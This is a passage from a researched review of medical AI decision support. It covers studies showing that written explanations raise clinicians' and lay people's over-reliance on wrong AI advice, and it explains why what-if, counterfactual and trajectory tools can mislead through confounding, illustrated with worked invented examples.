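| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students gave the AI too much weight even without explanations. With explanations, the implied accuracy rose by three or four points in both rows. If the reasons had helped students tell good advice from bad, it would have risen in the first row and fallen in the second. The results fit Khanna and colleagues' theory that a language model writes equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, although changes of mind are only indirect evidence of how convincing the reasons were.

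Two further conclusions from Khanna and colleagues are weaker. Some students saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points among these students and by 3.1 points among the others. Khanna and colleagues take this as evidence that stating uncertainty makes explanations more harmful, but the reported standard errors imply that a gap this large could easily be due to chance. Among students who received explanations with wrong advice, those who saw probabilities also gave more weight to the correct drug (11.6%) than those who saw a single recommendation (7.3%).

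They also suggest giving explanations only to less competent clinicians, and estimate a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything to everyone. But the 4.7 points apply only to the half of the students who would receive explanations. Averaged over all the students, the gain is about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining everything to everyone.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps among 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

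When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. Kayser and colleagues call this severe over-reliance, but participants agreed with the AI only slightly more often with written explanations (67.3%) than in the other conditions (63.8% on average). Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

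Even so, participants liked the written explanations best. They also thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with written explanations, although it was right equally often with both. A hospital that let its staff choose would probably end up with written explanations, which made errors harder to catch.

### Lay people, students and physicians

Written explanations had a similar effect on people with no medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to say whether moles were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. An image model made each prediction, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons for it. Some participants saw these reasons, while others saw a heat map, a set of similar images or the prediction alone.

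When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose by 8.6 points with the prediction alone and by 13.4 with a written explanation. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with an explanation. The explanations themselves therefore added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss. The table compares these effects with the earlier results.

| Participants and task | Explanation | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong |
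|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students choosing drugs | Written | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Lay people judging moles | Written | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Lay people judging moles | Similar images | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Lay people judging moles | Heat map | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Hospital clinicians judging respiratory failure | Heat map | +1.5* | +2.3* |

(Percentage points, compared with the AI's advice alone. *Standard and biased models, instead of right and wrong advice.)

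After statistical adjustment, written explanations increased the loss from wrong predictions by 4.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so the true effect could be small. In one example of how the explanations misled people, the image model had classified an odd-looking but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign for melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

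Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, in which they had to name the skin disease in each image and could list three possibilities. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the biomedical informatics department at Columbia, the lead researcher's university, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations.

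That resilience is less impressive than it sounds, because without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases. The AI was right in about 79%, so a physician who always put its suggestion first would have done more than twice as well. The physicians avoided being misled partly by ignoring a lot of good advice or listing it second or third.

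Experience probably made some difference, because medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. The physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation. An experienced doctor's ability to resist a bad argument may therefore depend on already having a diagnosis to compare it with.

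### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than working out the answer alone. If reading and judging the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may as well accept the AI's answer, so over-reliance need not mean that they are gullible.

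In the experiment, 731 people recruited online had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it would discover the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which took much longer to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help because they were laborious to match to the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route turned blue where it crossed the wall, and no one accepted a wrong answer.

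The choice can be written as a simple rule. A person should check the AI's answer when

cost of checking < chance the AI is wrong × chance the check reveals the error × value of avoiding the error

Suppose, using invented figures, that a check takes two minutes, the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the check reveals half of its errors. Checking is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than 40 minutes of the clinician's time. An explanation that cut the check to 30 seconds and revealed every error would lower that threshold to five minutes. An explanation that only convinced the clinician that the AI was wrong in 2% of cases would raise it to 200 minutes. The same explanation can make checking easier and also make it seem less necessary, so the two accounts of how explanations work are compatible.

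The medical students' results fit the cost-benefit account well. In one of their cases, a 68-year-old man had survived a heart attack and had very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The AI gave 70% to a statin and 30% to a fibrate, and its explanation listed his test results and gave reasons for prioritizing the statin. A student could easily check that the test results were copied correctly. But the choice depended on whether triglycerides that high should change the priority, and a student who knew the answer could have chosen the drug without the explanation.

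The cost-benefit account only partly explains the chest X-ray results of Kayser and colleagues. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a written explanation and 43.1 with both. Written explanations slowed the task, so the account correctly predicts that they would not reduce over-reliance. But it doesn't explain why people did worse on wrong advice with written explanations than with heat maps, unless the text also made the AI seem more reliable. People took the longest with both, but still did better on wrong advice than with text alone. The heat map may have helped by showing readers where to look for what the text described, making errors easier to find even though checking took no less time.

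Dermatologists may have benefited for the same reason in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024). The 76 participants were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, and experienced dermatologists gained about as much as others. This is the clearest evidence that explanations can help specialists, but it does not show that the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy would also rise if the explanations persuaded them to accept more correct predictions.

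Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to medicine, where the stakes are higher and explanations are less complete. The explanation in their study was a highlighted route that contained everything a person needed to check the answer, and a wrong answer always left a visible flaw. A heat map or a paragraph about an X-ray may leave out information a clinician needs to check the answer, and may show no sign of an error.

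### What would make an error visible

An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the AI is wrong and the clinician can see the difference. Kayser and colleagues tested this by having three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI was wrong, participants were better at rejecting its advice if the explanation contained obvious mistakes. If the written explanation was mostly accurate, they were about ten percentage points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. An explanation can be mostly accurate even when the advice is wrong, for example if it describes the shadows on an X-ray correctly but attributes them to the wrong disease.

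The value of a visible flaw depends on how often it appears in each situation. Take an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and suppose its explanations contain an obvious mistake in 12 of the 20 wrong cases and 8 of the 80 right ones. A clinician who notices a mistake then knows that the AI is wrong with a probability of 60%, up from 20%. If the explanation looks sound, the probability falls to 10%. But if mistakes were equally common in right and wrong cases, noticing one would tell the clinician nothing about the diagnosis. (All figures invented.)

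Feature rankings often don't help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations, warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. A sepsis model might list fever and a fast heart rate for a patient with sepsis and for a patient with influenza. The list would be accurate both times but wouldn't help the doctor tell which warning was false. In the asthma example, by contrast, the model had learned a false rule that a doctor could recognise. Explanations are better suited to finding faults of that kind, which developers could look for before anyone used the model on patients.

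The case of the woman whose ECG machine wrongly printed "atrial fibrillation" shows what a more useful explanation would contain. If the machine had added "irregular rhythm", the doctor would have seen an irregular rhythm on the trace, because her extra beats also made it irregular, and felt more confident in the wrong diagnosis. P waves, the small bumps before normal heartbeats, are absent in atrial fibrillation. If the machine had instead printed "no P waves" and marked where they should be, the doctor could have seen the bumps on the trace within seconds and rejected the diagnosis.

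This explanation would work because its claim distinguishes the suggested diagnosis from the likely alternative, and the doctor can check that claim against the trace without first solving the whole case. A counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, could draw attention to the same sign. The claim also has to come from the evidence the software used. If a second model receives a finished diagnosis and writes reasons for it, as GPT-4V did for the moles, those reasons can sound plausible without showing where the first model went wrong.

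Even a good explanation of this kind would help mainly with errors of commission, because when the AI misses a tumour there is usually no finding to explain.

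## What do what-if and trajectory tools calculate, and when are their answers right?

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with palpitations opens a what-if display before prescribing the blood thinner. It forecasts a 4% chance of a stroke within five years. The doctor ticks the box for the blood thinner, and the forecast rises to 7%. Blood thinners prevent strokes, so this looks like a fault, but the software may be working as its developers intended. Doctors prescribe blood thinners mainly to people at high risk of a stroke, so in ordinary medical records the patients who take them may have more strokes than those who don't. The display has forecast the risk of a typical patient on the drug, whereas the doctor wanted to know what the drug would do for this woman. (All figures invented.)

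Designers of these displays often treat the two questions as one. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers and describe what-if analysis as a recurring design. They write that clinicians need it to see how a change in treatment or in the patient's profile could affect the patient's health. Their solution is to link the prediction to the patient's data, so that it updates when the user changes a value. A kidney specialist with 30 years' experience told them he could adjust a patient's drugs and doses to "see how these changes affect the patient's blood pressure". Recalculating a prediction doesn't by itself show how those changes would affect the patient.

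Four different calculations can lie behind a what-if or trajectory display:

| Calculation | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Input change | f(x′) | What would the model predict for a patient with these other values? |
| Counterfactual explanation | the nearest x′ for which f(x′) differs from f(x) | What is the smallest change that would alter the model's output? |
| Treatment simulation | E[Y(a)], given X | What would happen, on average, if patients like this one received treatment a? |
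| Trajectory forecast | P(future), given the history so far | What will probably happen next if care continues as usual? |

Here f is the trained model, x is the patient's record and x′ is an altered copy of it. Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment a, E means the average, and X stands for the characteristics that define "patients like this one".

### Changing an input

To make an input change, the software copies the patient's record, replaces one or more values and runs the model again. If a doctor changes a patient's age from 70 to 60 and the forecast falls from 12% to 8%, the 8% is a forecast for a different person who is 60 and has an otherwise identical record.

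Sometimes a doctor wants to know how new information would change a forecast, even though nothing in the patient's body has changed. The recorded value may be a typing error, or a laboratory result may still be on its way. Tools such as SepsisLab recalculate a forecast for tests that nobody has done yet. An ordinary prediction model can answer these questions if it is accurate for patients with the new value and if the patients who had the test in the past resemble this one.

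What-if results can be wrong when a user changes only one of several values that normally move together. Sheng and colleagues warn that blood pressure and heart rate often rise together, so raising only one may give an inaccurate result. The model's training data may include few patients with that combination. The software can't simply fill in the usual heart rate, because the right one depends on why the blood pressure changed. During exercise, both rise, but when a patient is losing blood, blood pressure falls while heart rate rises.

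Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan make the same point about loans in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). Suppose a bank's model uses income and length of employment, and an applicant is told that a higher income would have secured the loan. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and the bank may refuse him again. If he waits for a pay rise, both values go up, and he may need a smaller rise than the explanation suggested. In medicine, a drug, a diet and a haemorrhage can all lower blood pressure by 20 points. A what-if tool that changes only the blood pressure value would give the same forecast for all three.

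### Finding the nearest patient with a different prediction

In a counterfactual explanation, the user chooses an output and the software searches for inputs that would produce it. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the altered record must receive a different prediction and be as close as possible to the original, and should preferably differ from it in only a few values.

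Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote this as a minimisation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The software looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two records. The software increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the change in each input divided by that input's typical spread:

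d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between patients' values for an input and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a one-unit change count for less when patients vary widely on that input. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a model that scored women's risk of diabetes from eight inputs. One woman's explanation was that her score would be 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3.

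The choice of distance can change the explanation. In another test, the same researchers used a model that predicted law students' grades and looked for the nearest record to each student's own that would get an average prediction. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39. With plain squared distance, the nearest record had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. With the MAD distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. The plain distance also produced impossible grade averages for other students, such as −1.6 and 8.4.

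A single nearest record may be no use to a clinician, for example if it differs only in the patient's age. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that finds several at once. It chooses k altered records, c₁ to cₖ, to minimise

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

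The yloss term penalises records that don't get the desired prediction y. It falls to zero once a record is past the model's threshold by a set margin, so moving the record further doesn't reduce the penalty. The middle term keeps the records close to the patient. The last term rewards variety, because the determinant of K is larger when the records differ more. For two records at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at one unit apart and about 0.94 at three.

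The search starts with random values and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the total, taking at most 5,000 steps. The software then resets numerical inputs that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as this doesn't undo the new prediction. A user can also lock inputs such as age or limit their range.

DiCE changes each input independently, so its suggestions can include obtaining a higher degree while becoming younger. In a dataset on income, one suggestion was to get married, because married people in the data earned more. Mothilal and colleagues propose filtering out suggestions that break known causal rules. They tested DiCE on income, loan and bail data, not patient data. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) nevertheless calls it well suited to health care because it balances closeness, variety and feasibility, although suggestions with those qualities may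 not improve a patient's health.

Other methods also produce unrealistic records. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveys 100 methods and cites a finding that, for some of them, up to 36% of the suggested records fell outside the range of the real data. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) presents a newer method that adds a penalty for implausible records to a formula much like DiCE's. The penalty helps the user avoid records of patients who could not exist, but even a realistic record describes a different patient from the one being treated.

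Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022), in *A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations*, applied the idea to preventing type 2 diabetes. They used the records of 2,791 Canadian patients who later developed the disease and 2,791 who did not. Their method kept age and sex fixed and changed only values a patient might be able to control. On average, it recommended lower blood sugar, blood pressure and triglycerides, and higher HDL, the "good" cholesterol.

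Seven clinicians were satisfied overall but thought some of the suggested changes were too small to reduce risk meaningfully. By definition, the smallest change that moves a patient into the low-risk group ends just across the model's boundary, where the predicted risk is hardly lower. Lenatti and colleagues could require larger changes by shrinking the region that counted as low risk, but that wouldn't show whether the changes prevent diabetes. If low HDL accompanies the disease process without contributing to it, a drug that raised HDL would improve the patient's score without lowering their actual risk of diabetes.

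Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, distinguish counterfactual explanations from causal research by splitting a counterfactual into an "if" and a "then". Counterfactual explanation methods search for an "if" that changes a model's prediction, using whatever correlations the model has learned. Causal researchers start with a chosen "if", such as a treatment, and estimate the "then" in the real world. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they used no causal model, and wrote that explanations from an accurate one might eventually help medical professionals choose an intervention.

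### Why ticking the treatment box can mislead

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with the same disease, 100 have a severe form and 100 have a mild one. Doctors treat 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

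(All figures invented.)

The treatment lowers the risk of death both for patients with severe illness and for those with mild illness. But a model trained on these records without information on severity learns only the death rates for all patients combined, so when a doctor ticks the treatment box, the predicted risk of death rises from 18% to 33%.

To estimate what the treatment does, an analyst compares patients of the same severity, then averages the results using the mix of severe and mild patients in the whole group:

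risk if everyone is treated = ½ × 40% + ½ × 5% = 22.5%

risk if no one is treated = ½ × 50% + ½ × 10% = 30%

So the treatment prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients, but the display makes it appear to cause 15 because it compares groups that differ in severity. Without treatment, 42% of the treated patients, most of whom were severe cases, would have died (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 18% of the untreated patients. Treatment lowered the treated group's death rate by nine points, to 33%, but these patients were so much sicker that they still died more often.

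Collecting more records wouldn't help, because a million patients treated the same way would give the same percentages. The usual test of a prediction model wouldn't reveal the problem either. If doctors treat the next 200 patients as before, about 33% of the treated and 18% of the untreated will die, just as the model forecasts.

This kind of confounding, in which the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome, is common in medicine. *Protocol for the development and validation of a risk score* (Almossawi, Steventon and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to predict emergency hospital admissions after different treatments for advanced lung cancer. Doctors tend to give the drug carboplatin on its own to patients they expect to tolerate treatment poorly. A model that ignored this could make carboplatin alone look more dangerous than a stronger combination.

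If the model in the example knew each patient's severity, the treatment box would work. For a severe patient, ticking it would lower the forecast from 50% to 40%. An input change can therefore give the same answer as a treatment simulation, but the information has to be good. Suppose the records do include severity but sometimes get it wrong, equally often for every kind of patient:

| Patients with correctly recorded severity | Estimated risk with treatment | Estimated risk without treatment | Apparent effect |
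|---|---|---|---|
| Severity not recorded | 33.0% | 18.0% | +15.0 points |
| 80% | 30.2% | 21.2% | +9.0 points |
| 90% | 27.4% | 24.4% | +3.0 points |
| 95% | 25.3% | 26.8% | −1.5 points |
| 100% | 22.5% | 30.0% | −7.5 points |

(Calculated from the invented example.)

Even when the recorded severity is correct for 90% of patients, the treatment still appears to increase deaths. A developer's statement that a model "adjusts for severity" is therefore not enough to show that its predictions can be trusted when a user changes the treatment box.

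### The patients whom asthma seemed to protect

In the pneumonia model described in the previous section, which rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, the missing information was their intensive care.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, and 10% of those without asthma die after ordinary care. Suppose also that 20% of the patients with asthma would have died if they had received ordinary care. A model trained without information on treatment would predict a 5% risk of death for a patient with asthma and a 10% risk for a similar patient without it. Changing the input from no asthma to asthma would make it look as if acquiring asthma halved the risk. A counterfactual explanation might even state that a high-risk patient would have been classified as low-risk if he had had asthma.

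A doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs a treatment simulation, which estimates the expected outcome for such patients without intensive care. The relevant figure is the 20%, or something worse, but it doesn't appear in the records. If doctors sent every patient with asthma to intensive care, adjusting the data could not recover it. The analyst would have to find hospitals that treat these patients differently or rely on outside medical knowledge.

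The 5% forecast is still correct for a hospital manager who wants to know how many patients will die next winter if doctors treat them as before.

### When a treatment simulation is valid

In ordinary records, an analyst can see how patients fared under the treatment they received. A treatment simulation is valid when these patients can stand in for similar patients who received something else:

E[Y(a)|X] = E[Y|A = a, X]

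The left side is the average outcome if all patients with characteristics X received treatment a. The right side is the average outcome among those who actually received it, where A is the treatment each patient received. Shmueli and colleagues list the standard assumptions that make the two equal.

There must be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared under each option. Doctors often respond to things that aren't recorded, such as how frail a patient looks, and it's impossible to tell from the data alone whether this has happened.

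Comparable patients must also have received each treatment, a condition known as overlap or positivity (0 < P(A = a|X) < 1). The asthma example breaks this condition. Without overlap, software can still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other kinds of patient, and the display may not show that it has done so.

The treatment must also be well defined. If a patient received treatment a, the recorded outcome must be the same as the "outcome under treatment a" that the tool estimates. "Surgery" may be too vague if results depend heavily on the operation and the surgeon. A doctor could lower blood pressure in several ways with different effects, so "lower blood pressure" isn't a treatment.

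Finally, treating one patient must not affect another's outcome. This can fail with infectious diseases, or when one patient takes the last intensive-care bed.

Almossawi and colleagues, for example, aim to meet these conditions in their lung cancer project. They plan to use records from England of more than 20,000 patients to estimate the risk of an emergency admission within 30 days of the first dose, under each of four types of treatment. Clinicians and statisticians will agree in advance which characteristics affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and the model will adjust for them.

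One of the four types covers combinations of chemotherapy drugs, including "any other cytotoxic regimen", so its estimated risk will be an average over treatments that may differ in safety. All the patients received drug treatment, so the model can't estimate the risk of having none. A regimen with few early admissions may also do less to prolong life, so it isn't necessarily the best one. The researchers will plot survival for each group, but they call those plots descriptive.

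A study of liver cancer shows what can happen when the conditions are not met. In *Bridging the gap between hepatocellular carcinoma management guidelines and personalised medicine*, Wang, Bulte and Brady (2025) used the records of 190 patients to estimate how long individuals would have survived under other treatments. Their model contained four recorded variables: whether the treatment followed a guideline, the type of treatment, the waiting time and the survival time. Tumour size, cancer stage and general fitness affected the model only indirectly, through the researchers' judgement of whether the treatment followed the guideline.

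Wang and colleagues discuss two men in their seventies in detail, one with early-stage cancer and the other with a larger tumour and advanced disease. For each alternative, the model gave both men the same estimated survival: 11 months after a transplant, 32 months after ablation (destroying the tumour in place), 17 months with drug treatment and one month with supportive care alone. The one-month figure probably reflects how ill patients are when doctors offer only supportive care.

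The estimated effects of waiting are also hard to believe. For the man with early-stage cancer, waiting four months instead of three cut estimated survival from 35 months to eight. Waiting times were missing for 62% of patients, and the researchers estimated the missing values partly from how long each patient had survived.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their assumptions may not hold and that the estimates are hard to verify. They still conclude that the man with early-stage cancer probably received the best treatment, but their model can't establish this because it barely distinguishes him from a much sicker patient.

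### Treatments that change over time

The examples so far involve one treatment decision per patient. In hospital, doctors make new decisions every few hours, and each depends on how the patient responded to the previous treatment. This creates a problem that adding more inputs can't solve.

Suppose patients can receive a dose of a drug on day 1 and another on day 2. With the day-1 dose, 80% of patients have mild disease by day 2, compared with 40% without it. On day 2, doctors give the drug mainly to patients whose disease is severe. As in the earlier example, patients with severe disease then have a 40% risk of death with the day-2 dose and a 50% risk without it. For patients with mild disease, the risks are 5% and 10%. The day-1 dose affects survival only by making the disease milder.

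| Treatment plan | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| No drug | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34% |
| Day 2 only | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26% |
| Day 1 only | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% |
| Both days | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% |

(All figures invented.)

A doctor uses a what-if display whose model includes the day-1 dose, the day-2 dose and the severity on day 2. When the doctor unticks the day-1 dose, the display keeps the day-2 severity as it was, so the forecast doesn't change and the day-1 dose appears to do nothing, even though it does the most good. If the developer removes day-2 severity from the model, the day-2 dose will look worse than it is, because the sickest patients receive it.

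A valid simulation has to work forward in time. It first estimates how severe the disease would be on day 2 after the chosen day-1 treatment, then estimates the risk of death for each level of severity under the chosen day-2 treatment:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σₗ P(L = l|a₁) × E[Y|a₁, l, a₂]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the treatments on the two days, and L is the severity on day 2.

The conditions for a valid answer now apply at every decision. The records must include whatever influenced the doctors each time, such as the latest blood pressure and the response to earlier drugs. Patients with the same history must have had some chance of receiving each option. The plan must also be specific, for instance "repeat the dose on day 2 if the disease is still severe".

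Overlap is much harder to achieve over a long series of decisions. If half of similar patients receive the planned treatment at each of ten decisions, only about one in 1,000 will follow the whole plan. Almossawi and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by comparing regimens after the first dose only, although some patients in their data receive further doses within the 30 days.

### Trajectories and generated timelines

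A trajectory forecast uses a patient's record so far to estimate how their risk or condition will develop. The model learned from records that reflect doctors' decisions, so its forecast assumes that doctors will keep treating similar patients in much the same way. A low, flat curve may mean that the patient has a minor illness. It may also mean that the illness is dangerous but doctors usually treat it in time, in which case a doctor who treats the patient less urgently because of the curve could make the forecast wrong.

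Some newer models generate a whole future record instead of a single curve. Delphi-2M, published in 2025, does this for more than 1,000 diseases. These models work like language models, but they predict the next entry in a medical record instead of the next word. The probability of a complete timeline is the product of the probabilities of its entries, each one depending on those before it:

P(timeline) = Π P(eₜ|e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

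Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained such a model on records from about 340,000 patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The model reads a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and admissions in order. It then calculates a probability for every possible next entry, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats. One run might produce a blood test, a prescription and a discharge, while another might end in the patient's death.

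The researchers estimated a patient's risk by generating 256 timelines of the next seven days and counting how many included the event. If 13 of the 256 ended in death, the estimated risk would be about 5%. Chance alone could shift that estimate by nearly three percentage points in either direction, so a small difference between two what-if results for one patient may be due to chance.

Akagi and colleagues altered the records of patients admitted with COVID-19 in 2023, a year they had kept out of the training data, and tested how this changed the simulations. In separate experiments, they added up to 15 years to the patient's age, up to 200 mg/L to C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation) and up to 5 mg/dL to creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function). Simulated deaths increased as either blood marker rose. Simulated prescriptions of the antiviral drug remdesivir rose with inflammation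 and fell with worse kidney function, in line with advice at the time to use it cautiously in patients with poor kidney function.

The remdesivir result shows that the model had learned how doctors behave as well as how the disease progresses. When it simulates a patient with failing kidneys, it also simulates doctors who withhold the drug. The higher death rate in those timelines could reflect the kidney disease, the missing drug or both.

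These edits changed one input value at a time. A patient whose creatinine suddenly rises by 5 mg/dL would normally have other abnormal results and perhaps a diagnosis of kidney failure, but the edited record would contain neither unless the patient already had them. Adding 15 years to someone's age produces a forecast for an older patient with the same medical history. It doesn't show what would happen if this patient delayed treatment, although the researchers suggest that showing patients the higher death rates at older ages could encourage them to start treatment sooner.

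Akagi and colleagues did not simulate different treatment choices. They call this a critical goal that requires robust causal modelling, but say they left it out because of "unresolved methodological challenges". Software could force remdesivir into every timeline and compare the results with timelines that never include it. That would follow the forward-in-time method described above, but the comparison would be valid only if the records contained the doctors' reasons for prescribing the drug. This model had no direct record of how breathless a patient looked, for example.

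The evidence for the simulations is also limited. Nobody can know what would have happened to these patients with different blood results, so the researchers checked whether outcomes moved in the direction that medical knowledge predicts. According to their methods, they compared the edited simulations with what happened to the real patients. A simulator that exaggerated everyone's risk of death could pass that test. The steady rise in risk from smaller to larger edits is more convincing.

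The expected pattern mostly did not appear for age. Deaths rose clearly only with 15 extra years, and neither remdesivir use nor long hospital stays changed consistently. Akagi and colleagues suggest that the patients were already old and that infection-control rules determined the length of many stays, so the model may have been right. That is possible, but a test is weak if researchers can interpret either result in the model's favour.

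### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can alter the treatment that patients receive, and so alter the outcome it was meant to predict. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain brain injury die with full intensive care and 90% die without it. In the past, doctors gave full care to half of them, so 75% died, and a model trained on those records forecasts 75%. A hospital then decides to stop intensive care for any patient with a forecast above 70%. Now 90% of these patients die. (All figures invented.)

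The bleak forecast is self-fulfilling, so checking it against the deaths seems to confirm it, and even to show that it slightly underestimated the risk. If the developer retrains the model on the new records, it will forecast a 90% risk of death, and the hospital will have even less reason to reconsider. Yet 30 more patients in every 100 would have survived if all of them had received full care.

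A helpful forecast can have the opposite problem and look wrong because doctors acted on it. Suppose an alert correctly identifies patients who have a 20% risk of dying from sepsis, and prompt treatment cuts their deaths to 10%. Someone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes will conclude that the software forecasts twice the true risk. If the developer retrains the model on the new records to correct this, it will forecast 10%. Doctors may then treat these patients less urgently, and deaths will rise again. The pneumonia model was also trained on records of patients whose risk treatment had lowered, but in that case doctors had recognised the danger without an alert.

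According to Almossawi and colleagues, ordinary prediction models tend to fail when clinicians use them to choose treatments, partly because using the model changes who receives which treatment, so the patterns it learned no longer hold. A forecast that names the treatment is more stable. For example, a forecast of 20% risk without early antibiotics and 10% with them can remain true whatever the doctor decides, as long as the treatment works as well as before.

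### Checking predictions about treatments not given

Researchers can check an ordinary forecast by waiting to see what happens. If about 12% of patients with a forecast of 12% have a stroke, the forecast was accurate for that group. With a treatment simulation, they can observe each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received.

One way to correct this is to give extra weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for people like them. In the example with severe and mild patients, 80% of severe patients were treated, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. Only 20% of mild patients were treated, so each treated mild patient counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted number of deaths is 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. This is the correct risk if everyone is treated, compared with the misleading 33% from the model without severity.

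But the check works only if the researchers know how severe each patient's disease was. Without that information, they would see that half of all patients received treatment and count each treated patient twice. They would get 66 deaths out of 200, or 33%, which would appear to confirm the faulty model. A validation study that uses the same incomplete records as the model can repeat the model's mistake. Almossawi and colleagues plan to use performance measures designed for this type of prediction, and their results will depend on the same assumption.

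A randomised trial provides a much stronger test, because chance decides who receives the treatment, so recorded and unrecorded characteristics balance out on average. Researchers can apply the simulation to the trial's patients and see whether it predicts the average benefit. They can also check whether the patients with the largest predicted benefit gained more than the others. Trials often exclude the oldest and sickest patients, though, so a simulation that passes may still be wrong for the patient a doctor is treating.

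Even a perfect trial can't verify a prediction of how a treatment will affect one person. Suppose 30% of patients die without a treatment and 22.5% die with it. Out of every 100 patients, the treatment might save 7.5 and harm nobody, or it might save all 30 who would have died and kill 22.5 who would have lived. The trial results would be the same in both cases, because no patient can be observed both with and without the treatment at the same time. If a display shows that a treatment would lower a patient's risk from 30% to 22.5%, researchers can check only whether those figures are right on average for similar patients.

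## Do what-if and trajectory tools improve clinicians' decisions?

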